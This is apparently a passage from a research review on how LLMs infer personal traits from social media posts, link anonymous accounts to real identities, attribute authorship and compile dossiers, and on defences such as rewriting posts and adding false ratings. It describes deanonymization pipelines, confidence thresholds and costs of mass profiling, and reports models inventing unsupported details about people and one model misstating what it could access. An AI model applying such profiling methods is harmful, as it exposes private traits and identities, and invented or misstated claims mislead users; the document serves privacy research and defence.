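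Using one LLM to help label a test for other LLMs can also inflate their scores. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) examined this problem in a different task, labelling quotations. A Llama model's F1 score was 0.44 against human labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. Labels that GPT-4 suggested and people reviewed also raised the models' scores significantly. The system *GraphProfiler* (2026) correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes in SynthPAI, but both problems may have inflated that figure.

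### Clues spread over several posts

*What Your Posts Reveal* (June 2026) introduces SopriBench, a test that uses photographs as well as text. It contains 50 invented users, with ten posts each and 1,569 images in total. The LLM Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a hidden profile of 28 attributes for each user, chose which attributes to reveal, and planned how to scatter the clues. The researchers took general patterns from 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese social network, without copying any posts.

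The posts in SopriBench reveal 781 attributes. Only 8% are explicit, and 63% can be worked out only by combining several posts. These shares reflect the dataset's design, and the researchers say the dataset is not meant to estimate how common such leaks are. The shares do make it a good test of whether a program can connect clues.

SopriBench also measures how much harm a correct guess might do. An ordinary accuracy score treats a person's country and street address as equally good answers about where they live. The benchmark's exposure score is instead

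Σ g<sub>j</sub>s<sub>j</sub> / Σ s<sub>j</sub>,

where the sums cover all the revealed attributes. Here g<sub>j</sub> is how exact the guess about attribute j is, from 0 for a wrong or missing guess to 1 for a fully exact one, and s<sub>j</sub> is how sensitive the attribute is for that user, from 1 to 5.

Suppose a woman's posts reveal her hobby (sensitivity 1), her home (4) and an illness (5). One program identifies the hobby exactly, finds only the city she lives in, and misses the illness. If the city gets half credit, the program scores (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0 × 5) / 10 = 0.3. Another program identifies only the illness, but does so exactly, and scores 5 / 10 = 0.5. Most people would mind the second result more, even though it reveals one attribute rather than two.

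The researchers also built Argus, a system that combines several models. It keeps a list of tentative guesses and revisits them when other posts add evidence. A checking step then removes guesses with too little support. The strongest baseline was a single LLM agent with the same search and map tools but no such list.

| System | Attributes found at any level of detail | Exposure score | Exposure score where several posts were needed |
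|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with tools | 63% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Argus | 71% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Argus without the checking step | 74% | 0.50 | 0.49 |

A model that read only the text scored 0.22, so the images contained much of the evidence. Argus's lead over the single agent was largest when it needed several posts, which supports the claim that keeping track of uncertain guesses helps. Without the checking step, Argus found more attributes but described them less exactly.

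However, the exposure score is closer to recall than to precision because it largely ignores false positives. A wrong guess scores zero, the same as no guess, and a guess about an attribute that the posts never revealed doesn't count. A program could therefore wrongly conclude that half the users had a serious illness without lowering its score.

The clues may also have been unusually easy to find. On average, ten posts revealed almost 16 attributes, probably far more than ten posts on most real accounts would. Gemini 3.1 Pro planned the clues and was also one of the models in Argus, which may have given Argus an advantage it would not have on real people's posts.

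More detailed answers are usually harder to get right. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several models could infer the interests and occupations of 383 verified Twitter users from 50 tweets each. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, identified the correct occupational group for 78% of users when choosing among 18 broad groups, but for only 62% when choosing among 38 narrower ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 68% to 56%.

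LLMs did not always beat older methods in that study. BART, a much smaller language model from 2019, got 70% of the broad groups right after seeing a few examples, slightly more than GPT-4o. The researchers again assigned the labels, after reading the users' profile descriptions. All the users had more than 500 followers and a profile description, so they may be more likely than most people to tweet about their work.

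### Starting from a username

Some LLMs can now look up a person's posts themselves. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested web-browsing models by giving them only Twitter usernames. It compared the models' guesses with the answers of 1,384 people who had shared their usernames and stated their age, gender, class and politics in a 2018 survey. These self-reports are better evidence than annotators' guesses, although some people's politics or class may have changed since the survey.

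GPT-4o was right about more than half of the participants on each trait, and so was OpenAI's o3 on every trait except politics. Alizadeh and colleagues call this substantially better than chance, since there were four age groups and three groups each for class and politics. But the groups were very unequal in size, so a program that always chose the largest one might have done just as well. One age group ran from 25 to 64, and the median participant was 33. The researchers had also merged three of the five answers about class into "middle class", and three of the five about politics into "moderate".

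The researchers also created 48 fictional Twitter accounts, and Twitter suspended 21 of them. Visitors to a suspended account can see only its display name and picture. The models still guessed, and were right about gender and politics about as often as for the active accounts. This suggests that they relied on names and pictures even when they could read the posts. A model from the company Mistral also answered the questions. It replied that it couldn't access individual Twitter accounts, but only when the researchers asked it to explain an answer.

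An observer who types in a username may therefore get a stereotype based on a first name and assume it came from years of posts. Accuracy was also very poor for some groups. Llama-3-8B-Web, a smaller model, labeled none of the invented accounts as female.

### Asking people about their own profiles

In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) asked 14 cybersecurity professionals to check what a system of LLMs had concluded from their Facebook and LinkedIn pages. The system took about eight and a half minutes and cost $0.16 per person. It separated information that people had stated, such as jobs and degrees, from what it had inferred, so each can be judged on its own.

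For stated information, precision was 97.9% and recall 96.6%. This is a good result for reading a profile, but it doesn't measure inference. Participants rated their agreement with the inferred items from 0 to 5, and the average was 4.73. Casoria and Romano call this a conservative estimate of accuracy because two participants who may have misjudged themselves gave most of the low ratings.

The participants' ratings seem too generous as a measure of how well the system infers undisclosed traits. The inferred items included a person's main skills, main language, career path and tone of writing, much of which follows closely from a CV. The participants also saw each description before they rated it, and people readily agree with plausible descriptions of themselves. None of the items was about health, sexual orientation or religion, so the ratings are almost no evidence of how well the system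 would infer sensitive attributes.

Another part of the study is more convincing because the system had to predict the participants' answers. Participants ranked four options based on their profiles, on topics such as their interests or how they like to communicate. The system predicted their first choice 52% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. It did worst on interests and best on communication, probably because a person's writing style appears in almost every post.

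### Conclusions without evidence

A prediction can be correct even if the person's posts don't support it. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of mental health inference from young people's social media conversations, recommends checking whether the available evidence could support a prediction, as well as whether the prediction matches what people report. For example, if most nurses in a survey sleep badly, a model that predicts bad sleep for every nurse will usually be right, but it uses nothing from their posts except their job.

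Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often LLMs make claims about a person that go beyond the evidence. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's home. Another LLM sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four groups:

- *Grounded* claims repeat what the person said.
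- *Reasonable* claims go one common-sense step further.
- *Stereotyped* claims rely on what people in a similar job or group are supposedly like.
- *Fabricated* claims have no basis in the facts.

The over-inference rate is the share of claims that are stereotyped or fabricated. It ranged from 35% to 49% across the models, averaging 42%, and fabrication was about three times as common as stereotyping. For example, a model might infer that someone is single, likes indie rock and lives in a minimalist apartment because they are a software engineer, went rock climbing and have a cat that knocked over a coffee.

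The models had only three facts to work from, far less evidence than years of posts, and some of the tasks almost required invention, so the 42% rate does not mean that 42% of what an LLM infers from a posting history is invented. The rate was 58% when models described a home they had no information about, but 27% when they chose a present, which they could base on a stated hobby. When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly to list what they could infer, only 0.7 to 4.6% of the claims were incorrect. An unsupported claim counts as over-inference even if it happens to be true of the invented person, so the 42% is not an error rate.

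The model's answer therefore depends heavily on the form of the request. If an observer asks for a list of inferences with evidence, the answer will probably be fairly cautious. If the observer asks for a vivid portrait of saltmarsh_wren, the model may add unsupported details, such as a husband, two children and a tidy terraced house, and state them as confidently as the ferry and the night shifts.

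A model's assessment of its own claims is an unreliable way to choose between models. Qwen3-8B, a small model, labelled 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the independent judge labelled 49%. For Kimi-K2.5, the figures were 58% and 43%. Self-assessment was more useful for identifying a model's worst answers.

Newer models have improved only modestly by this measure. The rate was 45% for GPT-4o-mini (2024) and 39% for GPT-5.5 (2026). GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models, and its successors may well find clues in a posting history that it would miss, but it is not yet known whether they also invent less.

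An unsupported guess can do more damage if a system stores it. In a small pilot with two invented people, Sun and colleagues had models keep a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. One profile kept the entry "urban professional lifestyle" even after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The researchers had instructed the models to keep earlier attributes, which partly explains the growth.

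Something similar happens with real users. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) reports on a study of 80 people's ChatGPT archives, in which the chatbot had created 96% of the stored memories without being asked. After one user requested bands similar to Nirvana, the chatbot recorded that the user liked Nirvana. The guess was sensible, but it was stored in the same form as something the user had said. Sun and colleagues recommend labeling each stored item as stated by the user, inferred from specific evidence, or generated without any. Without such labels, anyone who reads a profile of saltmarsh_wren could mistake a guess about diabetes for something she had disclosed.

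## How traits lead to a name, and a name to more traits

The age, sex, town and occupation that an LLM infers are also quasi-identifiers, so each correct guess rules out many of the people who could own an unnamed account. Once the owner's name is found, it can lead to more traits.

### From three traits to 25 people

Suppose an observer concludes that an account belongs to a midwife, a woman born in 1985, in a city of 8 million. One in 80 residents was born that year, one in two is a woman, and one in 2,000 is a midwife. If these traits are independent, the anonymity set contains about

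8,000,000 × 1/80 × 1/2 × 1/2,000 = 25 people.

But these traits are not independent. If 3,960 of the city's 4,000 midwives are women, learning that the owner is a woman rules out almost nobody. Midwives are also all of working age, so if equal numbers were born in each of 45 years, about 88 women share each birth year. The same calculation for the 40 men gives about one per year, so a male midwife who reveals his birth year may already be identifiable. Multiplying the proportions as if the traits were independent gives 25 people in both cases, which overstates how identifiable the woman is and greatly understates how identifiable the man is.

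The observer may also have guessed wrong. If guesses about birth year, sex and occupation are right 80%, 98% and 70% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right in only about 55% of cases. In the other 45%, the real owner may not be in the set of candidates, and an observer who keeps narrowing that set will then identify the wrong person.

Further traits shrink the set quickly. If one in 50 of these midwives has twins, and the account mentions twins, about two of the 88 women remain. Sensitive attributes narrow the set just as well as harmless ones. For example, only 60 women in saltmarsh_wren's town fit what the observer knows, partly because the observer has guessed that she has diabetes.

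### Matching records before LLMs

Sweeney, who found the governor's medical record, also measured how identifying such combinations are. She found that postcode, birth date and gender could single out 87% of the American population, according to the summary in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). A rough calculation shows why these three traits are enough to identify most people. People under 80 have 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and gender. In a postcode with 10,000 residents, that is almost six combinations per person. If each resident had a random combination, about 84% would have one that nobody else in the postcode shared.

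Tastes can identify people too. Netflix had published subscribers' film ratings without names, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. They needed only a handful of film preferences per person. Their method scored how similar each pair of records was and accepted the best match only if its score was high enough. A match exposed every film that the person had rated on Netflix but never mentioned on IMDb.

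### Learning from the wrong accounts

People often show on one site what they hide on another. *Identity vs. Attribute Disclosure Risks for Users with Multiple Social Profiles* (Andreou, Goga and Loiseau, 2017) measured both kinds of disclosure for people with accounts on Facebook and Twitter. A classifier compared the names, usernames, biographies and photographs on two accounts and estimated the probability that both accounts belonged to the same person.

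For a given Facebook account, the *matching anonymity set* contains the Twitter accounts whose probability is above a threshold θ. The user has *(θ, k)-matching anonymity* if the set has k members. An attacker's chance of picking the right account is

(1/k) × recall,

where recall is how often the right account passes the threshold. Suppose θ is 0.6 and the probabilities for four Twitter accounts are 0.9, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.3. Three accounts pass, so k is 3. With a recall of 60%, the attacker's chance is 20%.

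The measure depends on which network the comparison starts from. A Facebook account can have many lookalikes on Twitter while the same person's Twitter account has few on Facebook. When Andreou and colleagues compared the two directions, the values of k differed by at most one for only 23% of users.

They tested the classifier on 1,333 people whose accounts on both sites they knew, and added 7.4 million Twitter accounts with similar names or biographies. The classifier could match 22% of the people with 90% precision, and precision fell sharply when it matched more. An attacker who can't tell which account in a set is the user's can still learn the user's probable country if all the accounts give the same one, as in the homogeneity attack on the hospital's table.

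| Trait | Attacker finds the right Twitter account, and it shows the trait | All accounts in the set that show the trait agree |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 24% | 45% |
| US state | 11% | 25% |
| Birth year | 15% | 45% |
| Gender | 19% | 65% |

The figures for birth year and gender are probably inflated. Andreou and colleagues estimated both from Twitter users' first names and also used names to find similar accounts, so accounts grouped by a name like Sophie will tend to get the same estimates. The location figures are more informative, although accounts can agree and still be wrong. Across all sets at this threshold, the most common value was correct for 84% of users' countries and 58% of their states.

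Andreou and colleagues found that as a user's set of lookalikes grew, the user's exposure to attribute disclosure of their state first rose, then fell once the set became large. This happens partly because many accounts don't state a location. If 30% of accounts do, a set of one has a 30% chance of containing any evidence about the user's state, while a set of five has an 83% chance. For countries, the effect appeared only in artificial datasets that held constant the share of accounts stating a location. Someone who makes their profile more ordinary to avoid identification may therefore make their traits easier to guess.

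### Matching accounts with language models

These older methods needed data in comparable columns, such as names, photographs or ratings of the same films, but LLMs can compare ordinary posts. Lermen and colleagues first tested an *agent*, an LLM that can carry out a task in many steps using tools such as web search. They chose 338 people who used Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and usernames, they gave the agent a summary of each person's posts.

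The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for nearly all the others, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The agent did less well with people who had not linked their accounts. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and Lermen and colleagues used the agent to try to identify 33 of them who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct, although they could not fully verify them.

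To test larger numbers of accounts, they also built a program with four stages:

1. *Extract:* An LLM summarises the details in each account's posts, such as jobs and interests.
2. *Search:* The program turns the summaries into vectors and makes a shortlist of similar accounts.
3. *Reason:* An LLM compares the accounts on the shortlist and picks the most likely match.
4. *Calibrate:* The program scores its confidence in each match, and the attacker discards those below a threshold.

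The table shows recall when the threshold was strict enough for 99% precision. The classical method is an adaptation of the Netflix attack.

| Task | Candidate accounts | Classical method | Four-stage program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match a user's posts in one Reddit film forum to their posts in five others | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
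| Match a Reddit user's older comments to their newer ones | 10,000 | close to 0% | about 33% |

Most of the gain in the LinkedIn test came from the reasoning stage. Vector search alone had a recall of 4.4%. But the classical method was a weak baseline because it was designed for ratings and could use only 332 professional attributes, such as employers and programming languages.

The film test was a fairer comparison, since both methods used the same ratings, which an LLM had extracted from the posts. It was also much harder, because the program used only film reviews, and 48% of users had mentioned just one film in both places. At a looser 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. A person who discusses the same interests at length under two usernames is therefore at much greater risk than the average of 2.8% suggests.

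### How far the matching results generalise

Everyone in the Hacker News tests had once linked their two accounts publicly, so they may have been less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates recall. They argue that precision should still be similar for ordinary users, because an attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about them. But precision also depends on the number of right guesses, so the conclusion does not quite follow. If the web agent again named 25 wrong people but only 34 right ones, its precision would fall from 90% to 58%.

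In the tests above, each person the program looked for also had an account among the candidates. A real attacker will often search for someone who has no account on the other site. If a share π of the people do have one, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR).

Here TPR is recall, FMR is how often the attacker picks the wrong account for someone who has an account, and FPIR is how often the attacker picks any account for someone who has none. Suppose recall is 45% and FMR and FPIR are both 0.5%. Precision is 99% if everyone has an account, but 47% if only one person in 100 does.

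An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had an account, a version of their program would still find about 9% of the accounts at 90% precision. To do so, the program could make only about one false match per million people without an account. They tested only 5,000 such people, far too few to establish an error rate that low.

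### Naming the author of one text

An LLM can sometimes name an author without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

One test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor who wrote them had been made public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, named the right reviewer for 55% of them. On a sample of 2,000, with a public list of the conference's reviewers, it named the right one for 76%, although the list contained the right name for only 84% of the reviews.

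Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. Accuracy rose sharply with how much the user had written in the same forum over the previous year, from 2% for users with no earlier posts or comments there to 13% for those with up to 50 and 69% for those with more than 500. A username is not a real name, so this is not by itself identity disclosure. But if someone opens a second account to ask about an illness, a model could link the question to their main account, where friends know who they are.

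Correct attribution depended most on how much the model knew about the writer. Desai and colleagues separately asked Fable 5.2 to rate how familiar it was with each ICML reviewer, from 0 to 3. It correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of the reviews by people it rated 0. If saltmarsh_wren has never published anything under her own name, a model has little chance of naming her this way.

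On the texts from public sources, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those answers were correct. So an attacker could again keep only the confident answers.

A text's subject, as well as its writing style, can help identify its author. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers about language technology. Given five keywords for each paper, Claude Opus 5.5 suggested two researchers who might work on the problem, and at least one of them was an author for 12% of papers. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When the model had the full text and had to name an author, it was right for 76%. The link between subjects and researchers therefore explains much of the model's success, at least for academic papers.

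Traits that many people share can identify someone in combination, because few people have all of them. Fable 5.2 correctly named a reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability* and cited three clues: the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view about income and happiness, and British spelling. The model wrote this explanation itself, so it may not accurately describe how the model reached the answer.

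### From a name to a dossier

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can learn after identifying someone. They built an agent that writes a dossier about a named person, using only sources anyone can query online. All the subjects were consenting volunteers. In *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, Antipov (2026) reports that the agent started with a name and enough information to distinguish the person from others with the same name. The sources included social media, public registers and commercial databases, some of which search data from past leaks.

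According to Antipov, the researchers produced dossiers on about 140 people, and 89 read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. An average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost around $100. The readers rated the accuracy of their dossiers 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate of how long a person would need to do the same work was 30 hours.

Some findings had been secrets. The agent reconstructed the dates of one volunteer's relationships and found that two overlapped, which the volunteer said revealed an infidelity "I thought was well hidden". It connected another volunteer to her father, a colonel, although she said neither of them had written publicly about the connection. It also deduced a volunteer's home address from the name of the family's email domain, although the volunteer believed no website recorded the address.

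The news reports differ on what the 80% figure measures. Antipov writes that about 80% of people found at least one fact they considered extremely hard to find. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, says that at least one finding shocked 80% of them. Both put the median number of surprising findings at 11.

The dossiers also contained mistakes. Antipov reports that almost 97% of the readers found at least one, and that in a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% were uncertain. Both figures can be true because the dossiers were so long. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, a dossier with 100 statements has a 95% chance of containing at least one false statement.

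In one harmless error, the agent mistook a family's cat, which had a Facebook page, for a volunteer's sister. Another dossier included a false claim that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, and the volunteer said such a claim could end a career. According to 爱范儿, volunteers thought 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm. Such an error may be especially convincing in a dossier that is accurate about nearly everything else.

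### Lower cost and greater ability

Paleka and colleagues also compared the agent with three professional investigators, who could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI. The test had 88 questions about seven volunteers, on subjects such as family, relationships and where they lived. Antipov reports the results.

| Who investigated | Average cost per person | Questions answered correctly |
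|---|---|---|
| Investigators, in about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent with a small budget | $16 | about 55% |
| Agent with a larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. At these prices, investigating 10,000 people to the same standard would cost $2.84 million with investigators and $160,000 with the agent. Paleka and colleagues argue that cost has always protected online privacy because investigating the average person was never worth the effort. Seven volunteers are too few to establish a ratio of exactly 18 to 1, but even a much smaller saving would make many more people worth investigating.

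There is weaker evidence that the agent can find things people cannot. It answered 15 questions that none of the investigators did, but they worked for only about four hours per person, far less than the 30 hours that volunteers thought a dossier would take. Antipov notes that they could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they might in a normal case. Lermen and colleagues say that their models use clues a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the main change is the cost. Naming the author of one anonymous text may be a better example of greater ability, because a colleague might recognise a reviewer's style, but hardly anyone could do so for thousands of reviewers.

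Cheaper investigations can allow an observer to identify one person in an anonymity set, even if the investigations are no more capable. Suppose an observer knows the names of the 60 women who could be saltmarsh_wren. Briefly investigating each of them to find the one whose sister posts about diabetes in the family would cost about $17,000 at $284 per person, but only $960 at $16. The other 59 women investigated would never have used the account.

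## What reduces inference, and at what cost

Saltmarsh_wren has never posted her name, so software that strips names from posts would leave every clue to her traits in place. Limiting attribute disclosure requires removing or distorting the evidence for the trait itself, and that evidence is often what the person wanted to talk about.

### Rewriting posts by hand

A user can delete a revealing post or make it vaguer, which limits attribute disclosure and, to some extent, identity disclosure. But the user first has to notice which posts are revealing.

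In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell what an LLM could infer from a comment. Each of 240 American adults read four short invented comments and rated how likely an LLM was to infer each of eight traits from them. Each comment revealed one trait, and participants rated that trait as likely or very likely 48% of the time. Random answers would have given 40%, because those were two of the five possible ratings. People recognised clues to location most often (67%) and clues to occupation least often (21%). Daily chatbot users did no better than the rest.

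The researchers then told participants which trait each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that an LLM could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the participants' rewrites prevented the inference, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. In one comment, the writer said they got more respect for driving people around. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still suggested a taxi driver, while ChatGPT left out the driving.

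Wang and colleagues also sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Some rewrites used more than one.

| Strategy | Rewrites | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 37% |
| Deleting words | 41 | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 67% |
| Making the statement ambiguous | 14 | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58% |

They had aimed for equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites, so these shares are useful only for comparing strategies. Paraphrasing was the most popular strategy but the least effective, because it usually kept the clue and changed the words around it.

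Users would probably do worse with their own posts, since nobody tells them which trait a post reveals. The survey took about 20 minutes for four short comments, and few people with hundreds of posts would spend that long on every handful.

### Finding the posts that matter

A program could narrow the search. *GraphProfiler*, the September 2026 system that did well on SynthPAI's invented users, can also trace an inference to particular posts. It first has an LLM pick out the people, places, habits and relationships in each post, then joins them into a graph, labelling every entry with its source post. For each trait, the LLM guesses from the relevant part of the graph and cites the entries it used, which the program traces back to the posts.

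On real Reddit histories, which averaged 450 comments, the system typically cited only about 3% of a user's posts when guessing age or sex. To test whether those posts mattered, the researchers took 30 users about whom the system had guessed correctly, deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the graph and had the system guess again. The success rate fell from 100% to 73%, compared with 88% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. On SynthPAI, the rates after deletion were 66% for cited posts and 81% for random ones.

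Choosing the right posts to remove clearly helped, but nearly three quarters of the correct guesses about real users remained correct. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because the researchers started only with correct guesses, and a second guess can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the missing posts.

Deleting a revealing post from a long history leaves other evidence of the same trait. In the earlier example, five independent cues implied a 94% chance that a woman had diabetes. If she deleted the strongest cue, her review of a glucose monitor, the other four would still imply about a 66% chance. She could run the program again and delete more, but she would lose more of what she wrote. She would also have to give her whole history to an LLM, and a stalker could use the same program to profile her.

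Deleting posts doesn't remove copies others have already made. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, note that the Reddit comments in their study were already in several large public archives. Deletion also doesn't remove anything a relative or friend has posted.

### Adding misleading ratings

A program can also add false evidence instead of removing real evidence. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) describes a program that hides users' gender in their film ratings by adding ratings for films more typical of the other gender. *BlurM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019) reports that adding 10% more ratings to each profile this way cut a classifier's accuracy from 80.2% to 2.5%.

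The defence makes the attacker's guesses almost always wrong. Because the data recorded only two genders, an attacker who knows this can reverse every guess and be right 97.5% of the time, which is much better than without the defence. A good defence would make the guesses uninformative, so that reversing them wouldn't help.

An attacker could also notice the defence, because a few obscure films suddenly had many ratings. Strucks and colleagues therefore stopped adding ratings to a film once its total had doubled, and removed some ratings from very active users. Their version is harder to spot, but it cut the classifier's accuracy to 19%. An attacker who suspected the defence could reverse the classifier's guesses and reach 81% accuracy, compared with 76% on unaltered data.

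The protection also depends on details of the attacker's program. When Strucks and colleagues rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1, the original defence lowered the attacker's accuracy only from 81% to 70%. An attacker would get about the same accuracy by guessing that every user was male, because 72% of the site's users were men.

Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, avoid the reversal problem by choosing the false answer at random. Suppose 50% of a site's users live in Port, 30% in Cliffe and 20% inland, and a classifier places a certain user in Port. The defending program works out that one false rating would move the guess to Cliffe and that three would move it inland. It then leaves the profile alone with a probability of 50%, adds the one rating with a probability of 30%, and adds the three with a probability of 20%. On average it adds

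0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9 ratings.

If the attacker's classifier reacts the same way, its guess follows the site's overall pattern and reveals nothing about this user. The program doesn't need her actual home location.

Jia and Gong tested this on 25 cities, using the app ratings that Gong and Liu had collected from Google+ users. Without a defence, most of the attackers' classifiers were right for about 40% of users, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city. Changing three or four ratings per user brought most of the classifiers close to 10%. A version of differential privacy needed much larger changes for the same protection, because it hides a user's ratings in general, not just the clues to one trait.

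Some simulated attackers knew about the defence. One trained its classifier on altered profiles, and another tried to filter out the false ratings first. Filtering worked better than most attacks once the program had changed several ratings, but the filtering attack's accuracy still fell towards 10%. Jia and Gong accept that a better filter might weaken the defence more.

They left out attacks that also use friendships. In Gong and Liu's study, friends alone were better evidence than reviews alone, so false ratings would not change the stronger evidence.

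Studies usually judge the downside of these methods by how much worse a site's recommendations become. Weinsberg and colleagues call the effect of their method insignificant, and *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024) reports a slight loss for a method that worked best when it removed some of a user's real preferences. This measure leaves out the effect on people who read the false reviews, as well as new mistakes about the user. For example, if the added ratings make an adult's tastes look like a teenager's, an age check might flag the account.

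### Masking names and places

Changing a number can't hide a trait in written text, so posts need other methods. Commercial tools look for *named entities*, such as people, places, organisations and dates, and replace them with asterisks. This can protect well against identity disclosure when a post names its author or their employer, but it leaves a lot of evidence about traits in the text.

Staab and colleagues ran Microsoft's tool on 426 Reddit profiles of up to about 700 words each. Masking lowered GPT-4's accuracy in inferring the users' traits only from 86.7% to 66.3%. In an invented comment about beer, the tool masked "Belgian" but left "yebo", a Zulu word for "yes" that is common in South Africa, and GPT-4 correctly named the country. The tool's asterisks also made the comments hard to read. In a test with 50 people, participants considered only about 37% of the masked texts usable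 in an online conversation.

### Letting one model check another

Staab and colleagues proposed using an LLM's ability to infer traits as a defence. One model guesses the writer's traits from the text and explains which words led to each guess, and a second model rewrites those words. This repeats on the new version until the first model can no longer infer the traits or the process reaches a fixed number of rounds.

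An invented sentence shows how this might go.

| Version | Text | What the first model infers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Three nights on the ward, the 7.40 ferry was late again, and I had to check my sugar on the quay." | A nurse with diabetes who lives in a ferry port |
| After one round | "Three night shifts, my ride home was late again, and I had to check my sugar while I waited." | Somebody with diabetes who works nights |
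| After two rounds | "After a long week, my ride home was late again, and I had things to do while I waited." | Nothing specific |

The original contains no name, and a masking tool would probably have hidden only the numbers. The loop removes the traits, but the final version is of little use if the writer wanted to complain about the ferry.

GPT-4's accuracy on the Reddit profiles fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Participants in the human study considered 93% of the rewritten texts usable, although those texts had been through at most three rounds. When the second model rewrote the text without the first model's guesses, five rounds protected users less than two rounds of the full method.

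Precise traits were easier to hide than broad ones. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 identified the right city in only 1% of cases, compared with 25% after masking, but it still identified the right country in 46%. GPT-4 also based fewer of its correct guesses on direct evidence after the rewriting, and some may rest on stereotypes. If somebody writes about lipstick, a model will guess that the writer is a woman even after every direct statement of gender has been removed.

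The test did not cover health or sexual orientation, which many people would most want to hide. GPT-4 also evaluated its own rewrites. Other models of the time mostly gave similar results, but after the fifth round GPT-4's evaluation overestimated the protection by about four percentage points.

A later attacker can use a much stronger model than GPT-4. Stronger models are also better at rewriting, so protection for new posts can improve as attacks do. Old posts don't benefit unless their authors rewrite them, and an attacker may already have copies of the earlier versions.

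Longer histories are another problem, because a program that rewrites each comment separately can miss a trait that someone could infer only by combining several. The test by Staab and colleagues never used more than about 700 words from one person. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since rewriting 450 comments in five rounds would cost up to about $79 at the highest price they considered, or about $0.90 with a small model that could run on the user's own computer.

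### Keeping what the writer means to convey

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, try to avoid ruining posts like the one about the ferry. Their method, IntentAnony, uses an LLM to identify the writer's purpose, such as sharing information or expressing a feeling. It then collects the cues to each trait, limits how much the text may reveal about that trait given the purpose, and removes or blurs the cues that the purpose doesn't require. It might turn the invented sentence into "The ferry was late again, and I'd been up all night."

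The table compares several methods on Reddit-style texts by how often an LLM still inferred each trait. The utility score combines readability, faithfulness to the original meaning and similarity to the original wording. A score of 1 means no loss.

| Trait | Original | Entities masked | Two-model loop | IntentAnony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 59% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Place of birth | 55% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
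| Occupation | 57% | 35% | 23% | 20% |
| Relationship status | 76% | 49% | 45% | 34% |
| Education | 77% | 64% | 52% | 54% |
| Age | 50% | 38% | 33% | 40% |
| Gender | 89% | 79% | 75% | 73% |
| Income | 74% | 76% | 68% | 75% |
| All traits | 65% | 41% | 37% | 35% |
| Utility score | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Masking hid places well, as they usually have names, but did not make income harder to infer. None of the methods hid gender or income well, though some of the remaining accuracy may come from base rates, since these traits have few possible values.

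IntentAnony's main advantage is that it keeps the text closer to the original. On SynthPAI, it again had much higher utility than the loop but protected people less, leaving 41% of traits inferable compared with 33%. This trade-off is part of the design, since a writer who wants to complain about the ferry has to reveal that she takes one, and an observer can combine that with her other posts.

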